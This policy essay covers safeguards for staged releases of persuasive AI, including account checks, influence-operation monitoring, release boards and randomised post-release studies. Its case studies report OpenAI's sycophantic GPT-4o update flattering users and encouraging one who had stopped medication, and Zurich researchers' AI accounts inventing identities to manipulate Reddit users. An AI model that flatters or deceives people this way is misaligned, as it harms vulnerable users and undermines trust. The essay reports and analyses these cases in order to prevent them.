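Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another within minutes. Checking identity papers or company registrations makes a ban harder to escape, and it lets a developer cap the number of recipients for a whole organisation instead of for each account.

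A front organisation that looks respectable can pass such checks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community and claimed to be based in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work under false names, and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The institute would have satisfied a reviewer who asked only for a website and a plausible purpose.

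Identity checks also burden some people more than others. A dissident may need to stay anonymous, and a tenants' group may have no registration to show. It therefore makes sense to require identity or registration documents only from customers who want API access or a high volume of messages, and to exempt ordinary chat accounts.

Monitoring can catch some of what the checks miss, because investigators look for links between accounts. OpenAI's inquiry into the institute began with AI-written social media posts and led to the wider operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, reports bans on two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

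Plenty of real people hold that view, and OpenAI described the debate as legitimate. Investigators therefore can't rely on the content of the messages and have to look for false identities and common control. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, since it needs data centres and was judging accounts that campaigned against them. The conflict doesn't make the ban wrong, but critics would find it easier to accept if an outside reviewer had seen the evidence.

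Monitoring often comes too late, because investigators can't find a pattern until accounts have produced some content. The Russian campaign appears to have reached fairly small audiences, which could mean that OpenAI caught it early or that it was never effective. Monitoring also takes some privacy from legitimate users, and volunteers who share a template for letters to their MP can look like a covert operation.

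### Disclosure, memory and personal data

A rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI bars operators from passing them off as people. It does little to reduce persuasion itself, since labels barely changed the effect in the experiments described earlier. It is still worth having against romance scams, which depend on the victim believing that the partner is human. A developer can require disclosure in its contracts and train the model to admit that it is an AI when asked, but a scammer's software can delete the admission before the victim sees it. Disclosure does little harm to honest users, although some people may ignore a useful reminder because a machine sent it.

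Limits on memory and personalisation are harder to justify from the evidence. Personal information added very little to the AI's persuasive effect in the 2025 trials, so banning its use would make little difference within a single conversation. Long-term memory might matter more, but this is largely untested. Limits on memory can also make AI tutors worse by preventing them from recalling which sums a child got wrong the day before.

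A narrower rule would let the model use users' own histories but forbid customers from giving it profiles of people who haven't consented, such as voters on a party's list. Anthropic's ban on voter targeting covers part of this. The rule is hard to enforce through an API because customers can keep the profiles in their own databases and paste the relevant details into each request.

### Deep research and the missing API

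OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. On 25 February, it extended access to the $20-a-month Plus plan, with a limit of 10 queries a month, compared with 120 for Pro. OpenAI published the system card the same day and still did not offer deep research through its API.

In the card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world. The original wording led to reports that the company was holding back the API until it had done so. OpenAI then corrected the wording, and the current version still covers its work on persuasion but doesn't connect it to the API.

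Developers gained API access to deep research that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reported that the available versions were based on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. *OpenAI Launches Deep Research API and Adds Web Search* (anna, 2025), a software vendor's blog post, gives the date as 27 June, nearly five months after the launch in ChatGPT.

Persuasion was a plausible explanation for the delay. The tool's Medium rating for persuasion rested partly on its strict usage limits, under which a campaign producing 1,000 reports a month would have needed 100 Plus accounts or nine Pro accounts. An API lets customers order reports from their own software, so the monthly ChatGPT allowance no longer applies. *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that a task can take tens of minutes, so the tool was still slow, but part of the reasoning behind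 the rating had to be reconsidered.

By then, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework. Anyone who still thought the delay was a safety measure might have concluded in June that the company had finished its research and found the tool safe, or that it had broken a promise, though the corrected card gave no grounds for either conclusion.

A developer can avoid this confusion by giving the reason for each restriction, whether it is safety, cost, law or unfinished engineering. If several reasons apply, the developer should say which would be enough to keep the restriction in place. Saying when safety isn't the reason is just as important, because otherwise the public may count on a safeguard that doesn't exist. Whoever decides on API access should also read the safety report before publication, since that person is the most likely to notice a wrong reason.

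### Before the API and before the weights

When a user starts deep research in ChatGPT, another model asks what they want, and a model then rewrites the request in more detail. OpenAI leaves both steps out of the API, where customers can add their own versions or do without. The steps are meant to improve the reports, but a developer might well put a check for political campaigning in the same place, and the API would then lack that check from the day it opened.

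API customers also write the model's instructions and decide what the recipient sees. Some developers let them train a custom version of the model, and this training can change its persuasiveness by several points. Developers' contracts cover more uses than they can observe. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to companies using its API, customers of authorised resellers and the people who use products built on Claude. But a developer that has no direct contact with a reseller's customer will struggle to tell whether that customer's business is legitimate or fraudulent.

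| Restriction | In the developer's own app | Through an API | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on campaigning | Developer can close the account | Developer can cut off the customer, if it finds out | A licence term that is hard to enforce |
| Trained refusal | Works until a user finds a way round it | Customer's instructions may weaken it | Anyone can train it out |
| Speed and length limit | Easy to apply | Customer can join short replies together | None |
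| Verified accounts | Covers each user | Covers direct customers | None after the download |
| Monitoring | Developer can see whole conversations | Developer sees text but often not who receives it | None |
| AI disclosure | Notice on screen | Customer controls the screen | Up to whoever runs the model |
| Limits on memory | Developer controls what the app stores | Customer can keep its own records | Up to whoever runs the model |

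API monitoring also depends on what data the developer keeps. OpenAI stores certain deep research requests for 30 days unless the customer has a zero-retention agreement. These agreements protect hospitals and law firms, but they leave investigators with less to search if a customer who has one is running a campaign.

A developer should test its restrictions under API conditions before it opens the API, with testers who write their own instructions and try to hide what they are doing. Adding restrictions later is much harder because customers will have built products that depend on the model. For example, a new cap on the number of recipients could stop a charity's appeal halfway through.

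A developer that publishes a model's weights should assume that someone will remove every restriction and retrain the model to persuade. If that version would be too dangerous to release, better safeguards on the original won't help.

### A rule for lifting restrictions

Without conditions set in advance, a developer can keep a restriction longer than needed or lift it because the sales team complained. For each step in lifting restrictions, the developer should publish the condition for taking it, the evidence it will accept, who decides, and what would reverse the decision. The table gives an example for a model first released to selected testers.

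| Next step | Condition | Evidence | Who decides | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app for everyone | Refusals work and legitimate requests get through | Paired requests from both political sides; persuasion trial of the final version | A safety manager without sales targets | An update raises the persuasive effect above the published limit |
| API for approved customers, with a cap on recipients | Monitors can find coordinated campaigns | Test campaigns that outsiders run without telling the monitoring team | Safety manager, once outside reviewers confirm the evidence | Monitors miss a real campaign |
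| Higher caps and more customers | Approved customers keep to their stated uses | Audit of randomly chosen accounts | The same people | Audits find more misuse than the published limit |
| Published weights | Even a version retrained to persuade stays below the published limit | Trial of that version by an outside team | The company's directors, after outside review | Nothing can |

A developer could test its monitoring with planted campaigns before lifting restrictions. Outsiders could open accounts, invent an organisation and begin a harmless campaign aimed at volunteers, and the developer would count how many of these campaigns its monitors caught. This is a better test than a lack of known incidents, which would be weak evidence and is not one of the conditions for lifting restrictions.

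The number of test campaigns matters. If monitors must catch at least 80% of campaigns, catching 45 out of 50 isn't enough, because the margin of error runs from 79% to 96% and the true rate could be below 80%. Catching 90 out of 100 is the same 90% rate, but the range narrows to about 83% to 94%, which meets the condition. A developer should say before testing that the bottom of the range has to meet the threshold, or it will be tempted to use whichever figure lets it proceed.

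Release tests can't catch faults that nobody thought to measure. In 2025, OpenAI prepared an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with people. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other results were good. It launched the update, later withdrew it, and began to add sycophancy tests to its release process. A better rule would let testers with doubts pause a step for a week while someone designs a test. The pause would have to be short so that one tester couldn't delay a product indefinitely.

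OpenAI could withdraw that update because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version. Closing an API is more disruptive, since other companies' products stop working. Contracts could let the developer suspend outgoing messages first, so that a health charity's chatbot could keep answering parents' questions while the charity's campaign stopped.

A rival's release of an equally persuasive model can also be a reason to lift a restriction, but only if the restriction no longer serves its purpose. A delay meant to give banks time to prepare achieves little once scammers can use the rival's model. But a cap on recipients still keeps the developer's system out of mass campaigns, and the developer can still use monitoring to see who is trying to run them.

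### A neutral release board

A company that loses money while it restricts persuasive use has an incentive to lift the restrictions too early. One proposal is to give part of that decision to a neutral staged-release board. The developer would publish its conditions for lifting the restrictions and submit its evidence, and the board would decide whether the conditions had been met. Members could include election officials, fraud investigators, persuasion researchers and consumer advocates. Anyone who worked for the developer, a rival or a political party would be ineligible.

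The board should have a narrow job, such as checking whether monitors caught 90 out of 100 planted campaigns. People who disagree about politics can still answer that question together. If the board decided which political messages were acceptable, every party would want to control it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a related arrangement in which four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, all of which a release board would need. But evaluating safeguards gives outsiders much less power than deciding whether an API may open.

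That power is also the main difficulty. If the board took two months over each step, rivals could catch up before the developer reached general release. A single company's board would have no authority over those rivals, while a board for the whole industry might break competition law, since companies would be agreeing to delay their products. Board members would also learn early how persuasive a model was and who was about to get it, and campaigns would pay for that information. And if the developer appointed and paid the members, it could replace any who said no.

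Fixed terms and funding from several sources would reduce the last problem. To limit the delay, the board could have ten working days to respond, after which the company could go ahead and announce that it had done so without a ruling. A sensible start would be a board that can't block a release but always publishes its opinion, and the company would have to answer publicly if it disagreed. This is weaker than a veto, but it needs no new law, and after a few releases outsiders could judge whether the board's opinions were any good.

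### Equal access or vetted access

Vetting keeps out some scammers, but it favours organisations with lawyers, references and a long record, which are also the ones that already have the most influence. A governing party or a large company passes easily, while a new party or a residents' campaign may wait for months. If a government helps to choose the first customers, as happened with GPT-5.6, the advantage could go to its allies.

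Opening the model to everyone wouldn't make influence equal either, because one side in a referendum might be able to pay for 500,000 AI conversations and the other for 50,000.

| Rule | Larger campaign | Smaller campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Only the larger campaign passes vetting | 500,000 conversations | None |
| Open access without a cap | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Same cap of 50,000 for both | 50,000 | 50,000 |
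| No campaign access | None | None |

Open access leaves the larger campaign with a tenfold advantage, and vetting makes that advantage total. The shared cap narrows the gap most, but only if the larger campaign can't split itself into ten committees, each with its own cap. Preventing that requires identity checks, so even an equal-access rule involves a little vetting.

Early access should depend mostly on what customers want to do with the model. Fraud investigators and researchers can study a persuasive model without sending its messages to the public, so giving them early access creates little influence and may help others prepare. Organisations that want to contact the public should all get access on the same day with the same cap, because a month's head start before a vote can't be undone. The developer should publish their names so that opponents can object. If one side of a referendum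 can't complete the checks in time, the developer should keep outreach closed to both sides until people have voted.

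## Checking effects on influence and trust after release

In a staged release, some people get a system before others, so a developer can compare the two groups to estimate how the system affects people in everyday use. Trials before release can't show this because they mostly measure one conversation with a paid participant. The comparison is reliable only if the developer randomly chooses who gets access first. It is also useful only if the developer has decided which results would lead it to stop the release.

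### Turning a staged release into an experiment

Suppose a developer has a new version of its chatbot that is more persuasive than the old one. It recruits 20,000 users for a study, and a computer picks half of them to get the new version now. The other half keep the old version for three months. Everyone answers the same survey before the release and again at the end, and the developer calculates:

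Effect of access = (change with access) − (change without access)

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Measure | With access | Without access | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in news, out of 100 | 52 to 48 (−4) | 52 to 50 (−2) | −2 points |
| Agreement with a rent cap, out of 100 | 47 to 53 (+6) | 47 to 49 (+2) | +4 points |
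| Share of wrong advice that people follow | 40% to 46% (+6) | 40% to 41% (+1) | +5 percentage points |

Trust fell by four points among people with the new version, but it also fell by two points among people without it, perhaps because of a scandal at a broadcaster. The new version therefore accounts for only two of the four points. A developer that surveyed only people with the new version would attribute all four to it.

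The four-point effect is an average across everyone with access to the new version, including people who never discussed rent with it. If only half of them did, and the others' views didn't change because of it, the average effect among those who did was eight points. The developer shouldn't simply compare people who discussed rent with people who didn't, because someone who asks a chatbot about rent caps may already be reconsidering their view.

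Averages can also hide an effect. A chatbot that raises support for a rent cap by five points among supporters and lowers it by five points among opponents has an average effect of zero if the two groups are the same size. The developer should therefore report results separately for initial supporters and opponents.

When effects pass from person to person, it makes more sense to randomise whole regions than individual users. The developer could release the feature in five regions in the first month, five more in the second, and so on, comparing regions that have it with those still waiting. It shouldn't use regions that got the feature earlier as the comparison, because opinions there may still be changing in response to the chatbot. If every region got the feature, no comparison group would be left, so measuring long-term effects requires keeping a small group of regions or users without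 it.

Randomising regions makes the results less precise, because people in the same region tend to resemble each other. Researchers calculate how much larger the sample has to be:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed per region and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. With 1,000 people per region and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so surveying 10,000 people across ten regions gives about as much information as surveying 910 people chosen individually. With the 20-point spread in ratings assumed earlier, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect rises from 0.8 points to 2.6.

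### What spoils the comparison

People without access may still read messages that others wrote with the chatbot. Suppose the new version lowers trust by three points among people who have it, and their posts lower it by one point among people who don't. A developer comparing the two groups would estimate an effect of two points and miss a third of the harm. Surveying non-users in both open and waiting regions would show how much influence spreads, at least when messages stay within a region. These surveys would also include people targeted by scams and campaigns.

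A competitor's release can also distort the comparison. If an equally persuasive chatbot comes out in the second month, people in the waiting group can use it, and the estimated effect shrinks even if both chatbots are changing minds. The developer should ask people which other chatbots they use and report the results from before and after the competitor's release separately. A result near zero after that date means the developer's product adds little to what people already have, but the capability could still be harmful.

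If a developer issues a warning on the day it releases a chatbot, it can't tell the warning's effect from the chatbot's. It can solve this by varying the timing of both. In this illustrative example, the developer randomly divides people into four groups and measures the change in their agreement with a policy that the chatbot's answers favour.

| | No access yet | Access |
|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | +2 | +6 |
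| Warning | +1 | +3 |

Access to the chatbot shifts opinion by four points without a warning and by two points with one, so the warning halves the effect of access. If the developer had released the chatbot and the warning together, it would have seen opinion change by three points, compared with two in the group that had neither. That one-point difference could come from a weakly persuasive chatbot, or from a strongly persuasive one with an effective warning.

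A developer can randomise when each user sees an on-screen warning, which it can't do with a press announcement. Users who see the warning later go without its protection until then, so the delay should be short, perhaps two weeks, and shouldn't fall just before an election.

### What to measure and who has the data

| What to measure | How | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes on contested issues | Repeated surveys of people with and without access | Survey firms have the answers; the developer knows who had access |
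| Reliance on right and wrong answers | Questions with known answers, then a check on what people did with the reply | The developer has the conversations; outside researchers can test volunteers |
| Emotional dependence | Hours of use, and survey questions on loneliness and on distress when the service is down | The developer has usage records; health services see severe cases |
| Complaints | Counts by topic, compared between groups | The developer, banks, police and consumer agencies |
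| Detected influence operations | Investigations of linked accounts | The developer sees prompts; social media platforms see who posted and how many people viewed it |
| Trust in news and institutions | Regular polls with the same wording | Polling firms, universities and statistics offices |

Developers should measure people's reliance on a chatbot's right answers separately from their reliance on its wrong ones, because people's overall trust in the chatbot can fall while they get better at judging its advice.

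Complaints are the easiest measure to collect and probably the worst. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers considered AI-altered posts as trustworthy as human-written ones when nobody disclosed the AI's part. People can't complain about AI influence they don't notice, so developers can't take a low number of complaints as reassurance, though a rise is still a reason to investigate.

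No single organisation has all this information. The developer could publish the date each region got access, so that pollsters could compare their own results without seeing any personal data. Investigating influence operations requires closer cooperation, because a platform may see 300 suspicious accounts without knowing that one ChatGPT user wrote for all of them. That cooperation has been getting worse in the United States, where sources described weaker links between the federal government, the states and industry before the 2026 midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

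### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Companies already run randomised tests on their users, but a test can mislead them if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed such a test. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company tries each promising update on a small number of users and checks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and how they use the product. The users who tried this update seemed to like it.

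OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. It added them to the reward signals, which are the scores a model receives for its replies during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company then tested the model partly by measuring the same kind of approval it had rewarded in training, so a larger test of this kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

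Some expert testers had doubts, mostly about tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a reported case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

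Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a fault that lasted five days could affect a huge number of people.

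OpenAI responded quickly partly because the fault was obvious. Users could see that the model praised absurd ideas, and they shared examples. A model that moved people three points towards one party would give users few examples to share, and they might rate it very highly.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' judgement and the user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it said it would announce even small updates in future. These are sensible changes, but Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI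 had informed the people who received the harmful replies. Users can learn from a rollback notice that the model has changed, but someone who stopped taking medication after the model encouraged it needs to know that the encouragement came from a fault.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum by having AI accounts debate people who didn't know they were in a study. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", the symbol that users award to someone who has changed their view. The researchers' unpublished draft put the success rate of the two best AI versions at 17% to 18%, compared with about 3% for human users.

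These figures are weak evidence of how well AI persuades. The 137 deltas amount to about 8% of the comments, so the draft must have calculated its rates on some other basis. It also never went through peer review. The researchers compared their accounts with whatever humans happened to post, including hurried replies, whereas the AI wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose the best one. A delta is also a public gesture, and nobody checked whether people still held their new view a week later.

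The accounts also lied about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma, and in 46% it referred to the identity or background of the person it was addressing or of another group. At least one of these tactics appeared in 67% of comments. The AI's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. This makes the experiment more relevant to influence operations than to an honest assistant. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that a rule requiring AI to identify itself wouldn't be enough, and that auditors should also examine how a system makes itself seem credible.

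The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had contacted them. According to The Decoder, they especially criticised the researchers for working out people's age, gender and politics from their posting histories and tailoring arguments to them. They also objected to the invented identities, which included a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, some about trust. A Cornell researcher asked whether people would still believe they were debating humans, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. One reader of the article wrote that they would become impossible to persuade if AI became common in such debates.

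The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, calling the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit improved its detection tools and that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews.

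The reaction is good evidence that people resent secret AI persuasion once they discover it. It is much weaker evidence that trust fell across the forum, because people who comment on a scandal are rarely typical and these reports include no measurements of trust before and after. Someone could still compare the number of debates people started and deltas they awarded each other with the figures for similar forums over the same months.

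Developers should take the anger over the Zurich experiment seriously, because a randomised release is also an experiment on people. Swissinfo compares the Zurich case to a Facebook experiment that caused an outcry in 2014, in which the company covertly changed thousands of news feeds to see how this affected users' moods. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend public-interest experiments that are open about what they do.

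ChangeMyView had already hosted an open field study. For *Thread With Caution* (2022), researchers tested a tool that helps users notice and calm rising tension in their discussions. They approached the moderators first, wrote a public announcement with them and answered users' questions throughout. They then analysed 60 days of usage records. Field research can therefore be done openly, although it is easier to get permission for a tool that calms debate than for a bot that changes minds.

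Telling people that a chatbot may try to persuade them makes it less persuasive, so being open with volunteers can distort a study of persuasion. A reasonable compromise is to tell volunteers in advance that the company will give them different versions of the chatbot and survey their opinions, then explain the study's exact purpose at the end. An outside ethics committee should approve the plan, and volunteers should be able to leave at any time.

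### Politics in everyday conversations

People already use chatbots for political information. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already seen election details in an AI search summary. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. Neither source estimates the effect on a whole electorate.

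A developer could use its logs to check how many people asked about a candidate, whether the model's answers were accurate, and whether it treated both parties alike. The logs don't record how anyone voted, and a user who writes "you've convinced me" may only be polite. The developer could learn more by surveying volunteers repeatedly and linking their responses to their conversations, especially if it randomly varied which version of the model answered their questions. The volunteers would probably be more interested in politics than most users, so the results wouldn't apply directly to everyone else.

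### What threat reports say about reach

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it bans for malicious use, and many of these reports cover influence operations. OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. None of the five operations it described in May 2024 was above Category 2, according to SC Media's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*. Some later operations faked their own popularity. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes one that wrote posts and then the replies to them.

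Several operations in 2026 also reached few people. The two China-linked campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June got little or no genuine engagement, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the International Burke Institute was at the lower end of Category 3. Its posts got few views, though its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

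An account's following seems to matter more than whether AI wrote the text. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes how an operator linked to the Russian network Rybar used a single prompt to generate seven posts, which six accounts published. The posts got between 57 and more than 150,000 views each, and the accounts had between 827 and over 600,000 followers. OpenAI likewise concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that AI-generated content alone did not appear to have been decisive.

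In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first Category 5 operation. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one part of it, in which the Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. Polish media covered it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

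The operators also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. A separate Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. OpenAI found that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

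The Category 5 rating describes the whole operation, not just the AI's part in it. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and generating fake material with AI was only a minority of the workload. The case shows that an operation using AI can reach politicians, but not that AI's persuasive ability was the reason.

### Why few detected cases prove little

OpenAI can only find operations that use its models, and the ones it finds may be unusually careless. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told WXXI News that the Russians were caught partly because they drafted their internal reports in ChatGPT. A more disciplined group could write its own reports, or run a downloaded model that leaves no record with any developer.

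Bans and refusals don't necessarily end an operation either. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after OpenAI exposed it and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much larger effort already under way.

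Developers can't stop all influence by banning accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video from October 2026 that accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. The people using these tools weren't part of any operation and may have thought they were checking the facts.

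Election monitoring can also start late. The fake video appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that OpenAI opened its election monitoring centre on 29 October. The company was already investigating influence operations, but the extra staff arrived after some people had voted.

Even a low count is ambiguous. If a developer has a 10% chance of catching any one operation, it has a 12% chance of catching none out of 20. Planting test campaigns, as a developer might do before widening access, gives an estimate of the real detection rate. Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches:

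Estimated total = (found by the developer × found by a platform) / found by both

Suppose a developer finds 10 operations, a platform finds 20, and four are on both lists. The two lists contain 26 different operations, but the estimated total is 50. The true number is probably higher, because careless operations are easy for both teams to find and the teams may share tips. Both factors increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. The method also can't count operations that never used the developer's models.

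This doesn't show that hidden operations have a large effect, and operators exaggerate their success. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find events that they could take credit for, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes internal reports that used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' success. Threat reports can show which methods operators use, but estimating how many people changed their minds requires a comparison with people the messages didn't reach.

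### When to pause, narrow or undo a release

A developer can respond to bad results in three ways. It can pause the release, so current users keep the system but nobody new gets it. It can narrow the release by switching off a feature or a type of use. Or it can undo the release by returning everyone to the previous version.

Pausing a release does little harm, so weak evidence should be enough to justify it. Suppose the developer has said it won't accept an effect of more than four points on a contested issue. A comparison of regions gives an estimate of five points, with a range from 3.2 to 6.8. The true effect could be below the limit, so the developer should pause and collect more data. If a larger comparison of individual users also gives five points, but with a range from 4.4 to 5.6, the whole range is above the limit and the developer should undo the release.

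Checking often also produces false alarms. A developer that tests each week's new data at the usual 5% significance level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks. It can accept that risk if an alarm only leads to a pause. Before undoing a release because of survey results, it could require significance at the 0.5% level, which reduces the chance over ten weeks to about 5%.

The responses and deadlines below are proposals. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests a company can change a model's instructions within hours and restore an earlier version in about a day.

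| Finding | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated effect on opinion is above the limit, but the margin of error includes the limit | Pause | One day |
| The whole margin of error is above the limit | Undo | Begin within a day |
| The model argues noticeably better for one side of an upcoming vote | Narrow: stop campaign use for all sides | One day |
| People follow more wrong advice but no more right advice | Narrow: remove the new version from health and money topics | One week; one day if anyone is in danger |
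| Dependence rises more with access than without | Narrow: switch off the feature most likely to cause it | One week |
| A customer is running a covert campaign | Narrow: suspend its outgoing messages, then check similar customers | Same day |
| Trust in news falls more in open regions than in waiting ones | Pause while outside researchers check the result | Before the next region opens |
| Monitoring breaks down, or too few people answer the surveys | Pause | One day |

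A fall in trust should lead to a pause rather than an immediate reversal, because trust changes slowly and for many reasons. Without the last rule, a developer could keep widening access because it had stopped checking the effects.

Organizations that build on the API need to know these rules before they sign a contract, so that a charity, for example, can prepare a replacement for its chatbot. The rules can't cover published weights.

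Restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse changes in people's opinions, so the developer should also send affected users a correction within a few days. The developer usually can't reach people who received a customer's messages, so its contracts should require customers to keep a list of recipients and pass on corrections. If the customer was running a covert campaign, the developer should instead give its findings to the platforms that carried the messages and, before a vote, to the election authority.
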